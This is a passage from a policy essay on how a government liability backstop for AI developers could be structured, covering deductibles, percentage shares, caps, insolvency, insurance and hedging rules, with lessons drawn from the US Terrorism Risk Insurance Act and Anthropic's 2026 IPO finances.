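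A constant share is also easier to administer. Once the developer has used up its deductible, officials can split every valid claim 10/90 without knowing what the total will be. With brackets, they need an agreed running total and must decide which claims belong to which disaster.

That decision could change what the developer owes by billions of dollars. A defective model that harms a thousand businesses over ten days might count as one event, ten events or a thousand. If each business's $100 million loss were a separate event with its own deductible, the developer would owe the entire $100 billion, so it would argue for one event. Under the constant share, it would owe $19 billion if the disaster counted as two $50 billion events, $4.5 billion more than for a single event, because it would pay the deductible twice.

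Rising percentages have the opposite effect, since splitting a loss keeps more of it in the lower bracket. In the example, the two effects cancel exactly because the upper rate of 14.5% equals the developer's average share of a $50 billion loss. The developer owes $14.5 billion whether the $100 billion loss counts as one event or two equal ones. At any higher upper rate, it would gain by splitting. If it paid nothing between $5 billion and $50 billion and 19% above that, two $50 billion events would cost it $10 billion, $4.5 billion less than a single $100 billion event. A government that wants rising percentages can therefore cap the upper rate at the developer's average share of a threshold-sized loss.

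The ceiling works only if the deductible and the brackets apply to the same unit, such as a single event or a year's losses. If the developer owed one deductible a year but the brackets restarted with each event, two $50 billion events would cost it $9.75 billion under the rising schedule instead of $14.5 billion. Under a constant share, it would owe $14.5 billion either way. Applying the brackets to the year's total would remove this gap, although the developer might then try to shift losses between years. Barron and his co-authors extend their argument for linear contracts to agents who can shift results over time.

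The government might do better to vary the percentage with the developer's conduct than with the size of the loss. In an extension of Holmstrom's repairman example, the machine can also fail because of a part the repairman doesn't control. If the owner can tell which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when it was that part, and the owner can induce the same effort for less money. Similarly, a developer whose logs showed that it had shut its model down within an hour could pay 5% of the excess, and one that had ignored an alert for a week 15%. The size of the loss would then matter less as evidence of the developer's conduct. But the developer usually keeps the logs, so a large difference in rates would give it a reason to alter them.

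Rising percentages also work only if the developer still has money when the higher rate begins. A developer able to pay $20 billion would run out at a loss of about $138 billion under the rising schedule, compared with $155 billion under the constant one. A developer able to pay only $10 billion would run out later under the rising schedule than under the constant one, at a loss of about $69 billion, but the 14.5% rate would no longer affect it beyond that point.

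## Caps on the developer's share and the limits of its assets

A government could protect a developer from bankruptcy by capping what it pays above the deductible. The cap would also end the developer's reward for limiting the damage, as a plain deductible does, but at a higher loss. If the developer pays a share c of the loss above the deductible D until those payments reach the cap K, further damage costs it nothing once the loss passes

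D + K/c.

With a $5 billion deductible, a 10% share and a $4 billion cap, the developer reaches the cap at a loss of $45 billion. It then owes $9 billion in total, and would owe the same for a $500 billion loss. Precaution B, which halves a $100 billion loss, again saves it nothing.

With a lower share, the developer reaches the cap at a larger loss. At 4%, its payments reach $4 billion only at a loss of $105 billion, so precaution B saves it $2 billion per disaster, or $20 million a year. But a lower share also reduces what the developer gains from limiting smaller disasters. The table gives the developer's savings per disaster, in billions of dollars.

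| Reduction in the loss | 10%, no cap | 10%, $4 billion cap | 4%, $4 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 100 to 50 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 to 20 | 8 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 200 to 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.2 |

At any percentage, the developer can save at most $4 billion by reducing the part of a loss above the deductible. A high share limits that saving to the first few tens of billions of damage above the deductible, while a low share extends it to larger losses but saves the developer less for each dollar of damage prevented. If the developer also has a 3% yearly chance of a $50 billion loss, a plan to hold that loss to $20 billion saves it an average of $75 million a year under the capped 10% share and $36 million under the capped 4% share. Unless the government raises the cap, it has to choose between rewarding that plan well and rewarding precaution B at all. For a 10% share to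 reach a $100 billion loss, the cap must be at least $9.5 billion.

The cap also weakens the developer's incentive to stop a disaster that is already under way. In the earlier case of the faulty model, a shutdown costs the developer $200 million in revenue. With the capped 10% share, the developer has only $200 million left to pay once the damage reaches $43 billion. From then on it has no financial reason to shut the model down, even if the damage is heading for $100 billion. Under the 4% share, a shutdown at that point would still save it almost $2.3 billion in payments.

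### When the developer runs out of money

Insolvency limits what a developer pays even without a contractual cap. A developer with assets of W can pay at most W − D above the deductible D. If its share of losses above the deductible is c, it pays nothing more once the total loss exceeds D + (W − D)/c. With $50 billion of assets, that threshold is $455 billion for a 10% share, $230 billion for a 20% share and $95 billion for a 50% share. Halving a $200 billion loss would save the developer $10 billion at 10% and $20 billion at 20%, but nothing at 50%, because it would be bankrupt either way.

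*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the legal economist Steven Shavell, analyses the general case of a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Such a company acts as if the harm could be no larger than its assets. It takes too little care, does too much of the risky activity, and has little reason to insure against claims it couldn't pay.

Shavell found that limited assets weaken incentives less under a negligence rule than under strict liability. In the earlier case, precaution B costs $60 million a year and courts consider it part of reasonable care. Without a backstop, a developer that adopts B owes nothing under negligence, so it will adopt B if it has more than $6 billion to lose. Under strict liability it needs more than $56 billion, because B still leaves a $50 billion loss that would take everything a smaller company has. As before, the negligence rule works only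 if the court can tell whether the developer adopted B.

A backstop that leaves the developer paying a percentage of losses above the deductible can ease the judgment-proof problem for very large losses. Without a backstop, a developer with $50 billion of assets is bankrupt at a loss of $50 billion and gains nothing from precaution B. With a 10% share, its assets cover what it owes on losses up to $455 billion, and B saves it $50 million a year. However, the backstop also weakens the incentive for prevention. Precaution A, which halves the probability of the disaster, would save the same developer $250 million a year without the backstop and $72.5 million with it.

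*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites empirical studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of this problem. One of them, Judson Boomhower's work on drilling companies, also found that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. The risk of bankruptcy can encourage precautions too, because the company pays for them partly with money it would otherwise lose to its victims. This effect hardly matters for rare disasters, since with a 1% chance of bankruptcy, a dollar spent on prevention still costs the owners 99 cents.

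A developer close to insolvency may also gamble. Suppose it has $10 billion and must pay the first $5 billion of any loss and 10% of the rest, so its money runs out at a loss of $55 billion. It can shut its model down and end the damage at $50 billion, which leaves it with $500 million. Or it can try a repair that is equally likely to end the damage at $5 billion or $195 billion. If the repair works, the developer keeps $5 billion, and if it fails, the developer loses only the $500 million it would otherwise have kept. Trying the repair doubles the expected damage, from $50 billion to $100 billion, but raises the amount the developer expects to keep from $500 million to $2.5 billion. The developer would gain on average from trying the repair even if the chance of success were only one in nine.

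A written cap creates the same temptation for a developer in no danger of bankruptcy. With a 10% share and the $4 billion cap, the shutdown costs the developer $9 billion and the repair costs it an average of $7 billion.

These examples count only the money a developer has now. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* criticises the standard model on this ground, because owners also stand to lose future profits and anything else bankruptcy would take. A developer that expects to earn hundreds of billions has good reason to avoid bankruptcy, and would probably refuse the gamble if a shutdown could save the business. But the fear of losing future profits no longer restrains the developer once those profits are gone, which could happen early in a disaster that turns customers and regulators against it.

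A developer might also choose to have few assets that its victims could claim. Parra and Winter cite a New York case, Walkovszky v. Carlton, in which a taxi business had put its cabs into separate companies and deliberately kept each one short of capital. An AI developer could likewise release its most dangerous model through a thinly funded subsidiary. The government can prevent this by making the parent guarantee the subsidiary's share.

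### Why market value is a poor guide

The largest developers look too rich for a cap or the limits of their assets to matter. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and was worth about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, or $1.8 trillion including shares it may still have to issue, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The $14.5 billion that a developer owes in the example is about 1% of the lower figure.

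But market value is an estimate of future profits, and Anthropic's has changed by much more than $14.5 billion without any disaster. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after the company disclosed some financial details. In November, after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4%, the valuations under discussion fell to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. On the first day of trading, the value briefly passed $2 trillion before falling back.

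To pay victims out of its market value, a developer would have to sell new shares or borrow right after the disaster. Even another company's disaster could reduce what investors would pay for its shares. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business.

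Cash is a better measure of what Anthropic can pay. The company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the November share sale and related private placements raised more than $107 billion, of which about $2 billion was for shares the founders sold. Anthropic could therefore pay $14.5 billion without selling more shares.

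Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $20.28 billion at the end of 2025. Counting only that money, paying the deductible and 10% of the loss above it would have exhausted Anthropic's funds at a total loss of about $158 billion. By June 2026, the same calculation gives almost $1.3 trillion. A percentage that suits a developer's finances one year may be far too high or too low the next.

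Cash also overstates what a developer could pay, because suppliers and lenders have claims on it. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. The post itself counts roughly $800 billion in computing commitments and doesn't reconcile the two figures. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI will together cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available.

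At the lower total, the commitments average between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. If a disaster stopped Anthropic's revenue completely, the money it held in June would cover them for two to three years. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic has warned that slower growth than it expects could strain its finances, because most of its revenue comes from usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Usage could fall quickly after a disaster. Two customers provided almost a quarter of the company's revenue in 2025, and many large clients have no long-term contract.

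In a US bankruptcy, suppliers with broken contracts and victims with damage claims generally rank equally. A developer with $100 billion left, $300 billion of contract claims and a $14.5 billion bill for the disaster would pay both groups about 32 cents on the dollar. The company may also lose value. Parra and Winter point out that assets are usually worth less to creditors than to the original owners, because their value depends on the skills of people who can leave. This seems especially true of an AI developer, whose researchers could join a competitor within weeks.

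A government setting a developer's share should therefore estimate how much cash the developer would have left after a bad year with little revenue, and update the estimate often. It could also require the developer to deposit money in advance. If a developer borrowed $9.5 billion for this at 8.5%, about the rate thezvi reports for Anthropic's junior debt, and earned 4% on the deposit, the deposit would cost it about $430 million a year. That is over four times its expected payment under the 10% share. The cost would be lower for a developer that already held the cash, but a smaller developer might be unable to raise the money.

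### Caps per event and per year

A cap can apply to each accident or to a whole year. Suppose a developer with a 10% share and a $4 billion cap causes a $50 billion accident in March and could cause another in September. It owes $9 billion for the first. The amount it would owe for the second, and so would save by preventing it, depends on which kind of cap applies.

| Deductible | Cap | Cost of the second accident to the developer |
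|---|---|---|
| Per event | Per event | $9 billion |
| Per event | Per year | $5 billion |
| Per year | Per year | $0 |

If both limits are yearly, a developer that has reached them pays nothing more until the next year, like a patient who has reached the yearly out-of-pocket maximum on a health plan. This could remove the developer's incentive to prevent further losses when it matters most, because a model that has just failed may well have another fault of the same kind. The developer may also be distracted by the first disaster or in a hurry to win back its customers.

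A cap per event avoids this but makes more money depend on what counts as an event. Without a cap, a $100 billion disaster costs the developer $14.5 billion as one event and $19 billion as two equal ones. With the $4 billion cap, it costs $9 billion as one event and $18 billion as two, so the developer gains twice as much if everything is treated as a single event. Commercial insurers have the same problem in reverse and often set both kinds of limit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the example of a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits, which would count as one claim under a policy with a $5 million limit per claim.

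A higher yearly cap can be better than a low cap on each event. With a deductible per event and a yearly cap of $8 billion, two $50 billion accidents would cost the developer $18 billion, the same as with a $4 billion cap on each event. But if the developer had only one accident that year, it would have an incentive to contain the damage until losses reached $85 billion, instead of $45 billion.

*Insuring Non-Verifiable Losses and the Role of Intermediaries* (Doherty, Laux and Muermann, 2011) reaches a similar result for limits on what an insurer pays. It finds that a group of customers does best with separate deductibles and one joint limit, because a customer with a very large loss can use the part of the limit that the others don't need. A yearly cap on the developer's payments works the same way, except that the developer then pays more for a single large accident. The cap still leaves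 the developer with too little incentive after a large first accident. The government could solve this by applying the cap only to the first accident in a year. TRIA's $100 billion limit is also yearly, but it applies to the programme's total insured losses, not one company's payments.

### The case for a cap

Lenders and investors want to know the most a company could owe. With an uncapped 10% share, a developer that caused a $1 trillion loss would owe $104.5 billion, including its deductible. Such a loss may be extremely unlikely, but nobody can calculate its probability, and a cautious lender may charge for the risk anyway. A cap would let the developer state the worst case in its accounts.

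A cap would also make the developer's share easier to insure. Doherty and his co-authors study losses that insurer and customer can both see but can't prove in court, so the insurer pays a claim only if refusing would cost it more in future business. The premium must therefore include a yearly profit equal to the interest rate times the largest payment the insurer has promised. At an interest rate of 5%, insuring the developer's 10% share of a $100 billion loss would require a yearly profit of $475 million on top of $95 million in expected claims. A $4 billion cap would reduce those figures to $200 million and $40 million.

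Real liability policies are enforceable, so this overstates the cost. But the cause of an AI disaster might be hard to prove, and an insurer could then dispute the claim for years.

A government may also want the developer to stay in business, because hospitals and banks may depend on its models and its engineers may be the only people able to repair the fault. These are good reasons to protect the service, but much weaker reasons to protect the shareholders. A company can keep operating during a bankruptcy reorganisation while its creditors take it over. The government could also accept new shares in the developer instead of cash, which would reduce the existing owners' stake without taking money the company needs to operate.

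Governments can choose something between a hard cap and an unlimited 10% share, such as a low share with no cap, or a 10% share up to $45 billion and 2% above that. The table compares the developer's total payments, in billions of dollars, and its yearly saving from precaution B.

| Terms above the $5 billion deductible | Loss of 50 | Loss of 100 | Loss of 200 | Loss of 500 | Saving from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
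| 10%, no cap | 9.5 | 14.5 | 24.5 | 54.5 | $50 million |
| 10%, $4 billion cap | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | $0 |
| 4%, no cap | 6.8 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 24.8 | $20 million |
| 10% up to 45, then 2% | 9.1 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 18.1 | $10 million |

Even a 2% share would give a developer a reason to limit the damage during a disaster. If the damage had reached $60 billion and was heading for $100 billion, a developer that stopped it would avoid paying $800 million, four times the $200 million in revenue it would lose. The same 2% gives developers much less incentive to take precautions they must pay for every year, such as B, because the disaster these guard against is so unlikely.

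The government could also spread the payments over time. A developer that owed $9.5 billion above the deductible could pay $950 million a year for ten years, and each billion dollars of damage avoided would still save it $100 million in total. This helps a developer that is short of cash but still profitable, though it does little for one that has lost its customers.

A cap could also depend on the developer's behaviour. Under the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a company responsible for a spill loses its liability limit if it caused the spill through gross negligence or failed to report it. An AI developer could lose its cap if it ignored a serious alert or delayed telling the victims. It would then have a strong reason to meet those requirements even after the damage had passed $45 billion, but no reason to exceed them.

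When a company can't pay more, a government can still limit what the company does next. Parra and Winter describe a model by Biais and co-authors (2010) of a firm with limited liability that must work to prevent large, infrequent losses. In the best long-term contract, the firm may expand after a long period without an accident. An accident stops its investment and suspends its payments, and repeated accidents force it to shrink. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a limit on customers or computing power. The threat of such a limit would matter even to a company with no cash, if it expected to survive.

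### Who finally pays

Even a developer that pays its share without insurance doesn't bear all of it, because companies can generally deduct compensation from their taxable profits. At the US federal rate of 21%, a $9.5 billion payment would cost a profitable developer about $7.5 billion. Its incentive to take precautions stays the same, though, because it can deduct what it spends on them too.

Insurance could change the incentive much more. Suppose an insurer takes over the developer's entire 10% share for a premium equal to its expected cost, $95 million a year. If the insurer knows that the developer has adopted precaution B, it can lower the premium to $45 million, and the developer saves the same $50 million as before. The saving falls to $25 million if the insurer credits only half of B's effect, and to zero if it can't tell whether the developer has adopted B.

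The insurer could send inspectors to find out. It could also refuse to cover a developer with poor monitoring, or require the developer to shut a model down when certain alerts occur. But the insurer receives only a tenth of the benefit, as the developer did. It wouldn't pay $60 million a year to make sure the developer adopted B, although B is worth $500 million to society.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is more hopeful about insurers that cover a whole industry. Car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that develops safer technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. The paper favours a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, to cover the few leading AI developers against catastrophes. This insurer could spread the cost of safety research over all of them, and developers might share information with it that they would keep from competitors.

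Critics once attacked liability insurance for removing the deterrent against negligence. Parra and Winter accept that it could in theory make policyholders less careful, but suggest that the effect may not be important in practice. They draw mainly on ordinary liability insurance, and warn that cover for large risks such as pollution periodically becomes very expensive or disappears. AI cover would probably also become very expensive or disappear after a disaster, when the other developers most needed someone to check their precautions.

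Insurance is most useful for a developer that couldn't pay its full share. With only $10 billion of assets, the developer in the example would pay $10 billion for a $100 billion loss and $9.5 billion for a $50 billion loss, so B would save it just $5 million a year. If the government required it to insure its share, and the insurer could judge B accurately, B would save it $50 million a year. Victims would also be more likely to receive their money. Insurance doesn't strengthen the incentives of a developer that can pay its share, and may weaken them.

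The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would therefore have compulsory insurance begin only after a developer has used up its own assets, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Economists have also compared compulsory insurance with a requirement to hold a minimum amount of assets. The asset requirement may work better when a company mainly controls the probability of an accident, and insurance may work better when the company mainly controls the accident's size. The developer's share is meant to limit the size of losses, so this slightly favours insurance for developers that are short of money.

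A captive is an insurer owned by the company it insures. It would transfer a developer's risk only on paper, because its losses would fall on the developer's own shareholders. That preserves the developer's incentive, but the captive might have too little money to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* would not let a developer meet any insurance requirement through a captive that it alone owns.

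### Hedging, and the rule for securitised loans

A developer could also pass the risk to investors by selling catastrophe bonds tied to its own models, or by buying a financial contract that pays it $9.5 billion if one of those models causes a disaster. The investors would want a high return, but few would have an insurer's right to examine the developer's systems or order a shutdown.

US financial regulators faced this problem after the 2008 crisis. Lenders had been selling their mortgages to investors through securities, a practice called securitisation, so they lost little if borrowers defaulted. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress required the sponsor, the firm that packages the loans, to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. Six federal agencies issued the detailed rule in 2014.

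Sponsors can meet the requirement in two main ways, which resemble a percentage share and a deductible. A sponsor can keep 5% of every class of securities in the deal, so it bears 5% of the losses whatever their size. Or it can keep a piece that absorbs the first losses and is worth 5% of the whole deal. Once that piece is worthless, further defaults cost the sponsor nothing.

The sponsor may not sell the part it has to keep, or buy protection tied to those particular loans. It may protect itself against changes in interest rates, exchange rates or house prices in general, which it can't control. It may also hedge with an index of similar securities if its own deals make up no more than 20% of the index. For most kinds of loan, the restrictions end after two years or once borrowers have repaid about two thirds of the pool, whichever is later.

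A similar rule could let an AI developer hedge against a fall in technology shares but not against a disaster caused by its own models. The exception for an index would be hard to copy because three providers account for over 80% of AI deployments. At least one of them must have more than a quarter, so an index of AI disasters would largely be a bet on that company's own accidents. The restrictions would also have to last as long as customers were using the model, because an AI system doesn't become safer just by getting older.

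The mortgage rule exempts home loans that meet set lending standards. An AI backstop could similarly waive the share for developers with approved safety practices, but this would weaken incentives more than the mortgage exemption does, because the share is meant to reward precautions that inspectors can't see.

A sponsor has also already paid for the securities it keeps, whereas a developer only promises to pay after a disaster. A ban on hedging can stop a developer from passing on losses it could pay itself, but it can't make the developer pay more than it has. For a developer with $10 billion, the government could forbid insurance for the first $5 billion it owes above the deductible and require insurance or a deposit for the remaining $4.5 billion it would owe in a $100 billion loss.

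## What the US terrorism insurance programme shows

The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) already combines a deductible with a percentage share of losses above it, and Congress has renewed it four times since 2002. But insurers pay that share, not the people who cause the harm. No insurer has ever made a claim under the programme, so it provides an example of how a government can write such a contract but much less evidence of how well one works.

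Before September 11, 2001, commercial insurance normally covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers about $60 billion in current dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Webel's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2022) reports that reinsurers then withdrew because they couldn't price the risk, and by early 2002, 45 states had approved standard wording that let insurers exclude terrorism. A property industry survey counted $15.5 billion of stalled or cancelled building projects. The Congressional Budget Office nevertheless concluded in 2005 that TRIA seemed to have had little measurable effect on office construction or construction jobs, though it said other economic changes might have hidden a benefit.

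### From certification to the federal payment

The programme works in six steps:

1. The Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The insured losses must exceed $5 million.
2. Federal payments begin only if insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year. This threshold is the trigger.
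3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums in the previous year from the kinds of commercial insurance that TRIA covers.
4. Above its deductible, the insurer pays 20% of its losses and the government pays 80%.
5. Once the year's insured losses reach $100 billion across all insurers, the government pays nothing more, and neither does an insurer that has met its deductible.
6. The Treasury later recovers some or all of its payments through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies.

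An insurer with $10 billion of covered premiums has a $2 billion deductible. If it has a $12 billion loss, it pays the deductible plus 20% of the remaining $10 billion, for a total of $4 billion, and the government pays $8 billion. If the loss is $6 billion, the insurer pays $2.8 billion. Reducing the loss from $12 billion to $6 billion therefore saves the insurer $1.2 billion, or 20% of the reduction. With a deductible alone, it would save nothing, because both losses exceed the deductible.

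The trigger can leave a small insurer much better off when an attack causes larger losses for other insurers. Suppose an insurer has $100 million of premiums, and so a $20 million deductible, and an attack costs it $150 million. If other insurers lose $40 million, total losses are below the $200 million trigger and the insurer pays the whole $150 million. If the others lose $60 million, the total passes the trigger and the government pays 80% of the $130 million above the insurer's deductible, or $104 million.

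Under TRIA, an insurer can owe less once total losses pass the programme's trigger. This is mainly unfair, because insurers can't make a terrorist attack larger, but in an AI backstop it would be dangerous. Suppose a developer had the usual $5 billion deductible and 10% share, but the government paid nothing until the loss exceeded $20 billion. The developer would owe $19 billion for a $19 billion loss and only $6.6 billion for a $21 billion loss, so it would have a strong reason to let the damage grow. A government that wants to avoid small claims should use the deductible to do so, without a separate trigger.

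### Who repays the government

If the year's insured losses are below a retention amount, which was $42.7 billion in 2022, the Treasury must recover 140% of what it paid. If the $12 billion loss were the only one that year, the Treasury would have to collect $11.2 billion in surcharges for its $8 billion payment. Businesses paid $214.3 billion in 2019 for the kinds of insurance that carry the surcharge, so collecting the money in one year would add about 5% to their premiums.

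The retention amount is the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years. When losses exceed it, the Treasury must recover 140% of the gap between the retention amount and the losses insurers have borne themselves. Suppose a $100 billion attack falls on insurers whose deductibles add up to $20 billion. They pay that plus 20% of the remaining $80 billion, for a total of $36 billion, and the government pays $64 billion. With a retention amount of $42.7 billion, the gap is $6.7 billion, so the Treasury must recover about $9.4 billion. It can choose whether to recover the other $54.6 billion.

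For medium-sized attacks, the government in effect lends insurers money that their customers repay, while for the largest it may permanently bear most of the cost. The 140% figure reflects budget estimates and has little to do with incentives. According to Webel, Congress first set it at 133% in 2007, which made that year's renewal budget-neutral in the official estimate. The increase to 140% in the next renewal produced a small estimated saving.

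A bakery that pays $20,000 a year for commercial insurance would owe about $1,000 of the surcharge after the $12 billion attack. Any other business with the same premium would owe the same amount, however well it guards its premises. The Treasury can adjust the rate for cities, rural areas and different kinds of insurance, but not for an individual customer's security. Recoupment therefore rewards care only slightly, through the smaller surcharge a business pays if it has earned a lower premium.

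### How the terms have tightened

Congress intended TRIA to last three years. The renewals of 2005 and 2015 made insurers bear more of the loss. The 2007 renewal extended the programme to domestic terrorism but left the deductible and the federal share unchanged. The 2019 renewal made no substantive change apart from the later expiry date. The last column of the table applies each year's terms to the insurer with $10 billion of premiums and a $12 billion loss.

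| Period | Deductible, as % of premiums | Federal share above it | Trigger | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2002 | 1% | 90% | None | $1.29 billion |
| 2003 | 7% | 90% | None | $1.83 billion |
| 2004 | 10% | 90% | None | $2.10 billion |
| 2005 | 15% | 90% | None | $2.55 billion |
| 2006 | 17.5% | 90% | $50 million, from April | $2.78 billion |
| 2007–2015 | 20% | 85% | $100 million | $3.50 billion |
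| 2016–2019 | 20% | 84%, falling to 81% | $120 million, rising to $180 million | $3.60 billion, rising to $3.90 billion |
| 2020 onwards | 20% | 80% | $200 million | $4.00 billion |

The insurer's payment has roughly tripled since 2002, mostly because the deductible has risen. The insurer's share of each dollar of loss above the deductible has only doubled, from 10% to 20%.

The original Act's stated goals were to share losses temporarily while the private market stabilised and to keep terrorism insurance available and affordable for businesses. The tighter terms follow from the first goal, since a government that wants private insurers to take over has to give them more of the risk. Successive administrations also worried about the cost. President Obama's budgets proposed scaling the programme back, and the first Trump administration said it was considering reforms to reduce taxpayers' exposure.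 Reducing moral hazard was not a stated goal. Congress evidently didn't choose 20% by estimating how much more careful it would make anyone, so the number is no guide to the right share for an AI developer.

Insurers and their customers accepted the tighter terms. In brokers' surveys cited by Webel, the proportion of businesses buying terrorism cover rose from 27% in 2003 to 58% in 2005, and it has stayed near 60% since. The typical price fell from over 7% of the property premium in 2003 to around 3% a decade later. So more businesses bought cover, at lower prices, while insurers' share of losses rose. But there were no large attacks in those years, and TRIA requires insurers to offer the cover, so nobody can tell how many insurers would have stayed in the market by choice.

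An older US programme did hand its risk back to private companies. After riots in the late 1960s, insurers withdrew from the affected city neighbourhoods, and Congress set up a federal reinsurance scheme that charged insurers a premium and paid a percentage of their losses above a deductible. Private reinsurers eventually returned, and the programme ended in 1985. TRIA, by contrast, charges insurers nothing in advance, which makes it harder for private reinsurers to compete with it.

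### The 2026 renewal

TRIA expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it. The House passed H.R. 7128 by 373 votes to 15 on June 29, 2026 (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*), and the Senate passed S. 4395 by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both bills would extend the programme to 2034. They differ on key thresholds, so the two chambers still had to agree on a single text (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

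The U.S. House of Representatives' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) raises the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million for attacks from 2029 onwards. It leaves the deductible, the 80/20 split, the $200 million trigger and the $100 billion limit unchanged. As introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) changed only the expiry date and the deadlines for recoupment, which both bills move back by seven years.

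Most of the House bill concerns how the Treasury certifies an attack. The Secretary would have to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and finish within 90 days of the announcement. A Secretary who lacked information could take up to a year from the date of the damage. A certification would be irrevocable, and an attack the Secretary had not certified in time would no longer qualify. The American Public Power Association reports that the House loosened this timetable slightly at the Treasury's request.

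An AI backstop would need similar rules. A developer has hours or days to decide whether to shut down a faulty model, but certification could take months. If the developer thinks the government is 80% likely to certify the disaster, it expects to pay an average of 28% of each further dollar of damage, because it pays 10% with certification and the full dollar without it. Uncertainty about certification strengthens the incentive to contain the damage, as long as the developer could pay the uncovered loss. It also makes the backstop worth less to lenders and victims, who want to know in advance whether the government will pay.

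### What an insurer can do with its share

An insurer can't stop a terrorist attack, and it doesn't control security at the buildings it covers. Its 20% share can reduce losses only by influencing which customers it accepts, what prices and conditions it sets, and how it handles claims.

Claims handling is the part of an insurer's work most like reducing losses after an accident. Suppose an insurer has used up its deductible and suspects that a customer has overstated a claim by $3 million. If the government paid everything above the deductible, the insurer would gain nothing by investigating. If the insurer pays 20%, proving the overstatement saves it $600,000, so it will investigate if that costs less. It still wouldn't investigate if doing so cost $1 million, even though the government would then pay $2.4 million of the overstated amount.

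The backstop also affects which customers insurers accept. Suppose an insurer with a $2 billion deductible wants to cover two office towers, each worth $3 billion. One attack could destroy both if they stand side by side, but it would take two attacks if they stand in different cities. Assume that each site has a 1% chance of an attack each year and that the chance of two attacks in the same year is negligible.

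| | Towers side by side | Towers in different cities |
|---|---|---|
| No backstop | $60 million | $60 million |
| Deductible only | $20 million | $40 million |
| Deductible and 20% share | $28 million | $44 million |

These are the insurer's expected payments per year. Without a backstop, the insurer expects to pay the same either way and would normally prefer to spread its risk. With the backstop, it saves money by concentrating its cover, because it pays the deductible only once when both towers fall together. The 20% share reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

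Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011), in *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance*, looked for this kind of moral hazard by comparing how widely insurers spread their terrorism cover with how widely they spread ordinary property cover, for which the government offers no free reinsurance. The terrorism cover was less diversified, which they attributed to the federal backstop.

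The comparison has an obvious weakness, because demand could explain why cover is concentrated. The owners of landmark buildings in a few big cities are the customers who most want terrorism insurance. The study also predates the present 20% share, and it concerns insurers' willingness to accept concentrated risks. It doesn't show that building owners spent less on security, or that a larger share for insurers would have changed anything.

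Some evidence points the other way. Webel reports that insurers have generally limited their exposure in places that seem likely targets, which makes cover harder to find there, as one would expect if insurers still fear paying their deductibles. Prices also vary with the apparent danger. In 2009, financial institutions paid as much as 24% of their property premium for terrorism cover, while food and beverage companies paid as little as 2%. By 2017 the range had narrowed, with hotels and gaming companies paying 10% and energy, mining and construction companies paying 2%.

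These prices show that insurers distinguish between industries, but not that a bank could lower its premium by installing barriers. Pricing of that kind would pass an incentive on to the customer. The two sets of findings are also compatible, because insurers could limit their exposure in Manhattan and still hold more of it than they would without free reinsurance.

Insurers accept customers and set prices before any attack, so researchers can study those decisions even though the programme has never paid a claim. Nobody has seen how the 80/20 split affects the way insurers handle claims, or whether customers would tolerate the surcharge. Even certification, the first step towards a payment, is untested. The President called the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing an act of terror, but losses on TRIA-covered policies didn't reach the $5 million needed for certification.

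In one part of the programme, the share does fall on the party that takes the precautions. Some companies insure their own buildings through captives, which are insurers they own, and captives earned about $8.7 billion in terrorism premiums between 2002 and 2019. Suppose a captive with $10 million of covered premiums insures a site and an attack does $500 million of damage. The captive pays a $2 million deductible and 20% of the rest, or $101.6 million in total. Better fire protection that halved the damage would save the captive, and therefore its owner, $50 million. Comparing security at these companies with security at those that buy ordinary insurance would test the argument for a developer's share better than existing evidence about insurers does, although companies that choose captives may be more careful to begin with.

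### What carries over to AI developers

TRIA shows that Congress can write a percentage share above a deductible into law, raise it gradually and keep the support of the industry that pays it. Nothing about the formula is specific to terrorism, so an AI statute could use the same basic contract. It could begin with a 5% share and raise it by one percentage point a year while developers and their lenders adjusted.

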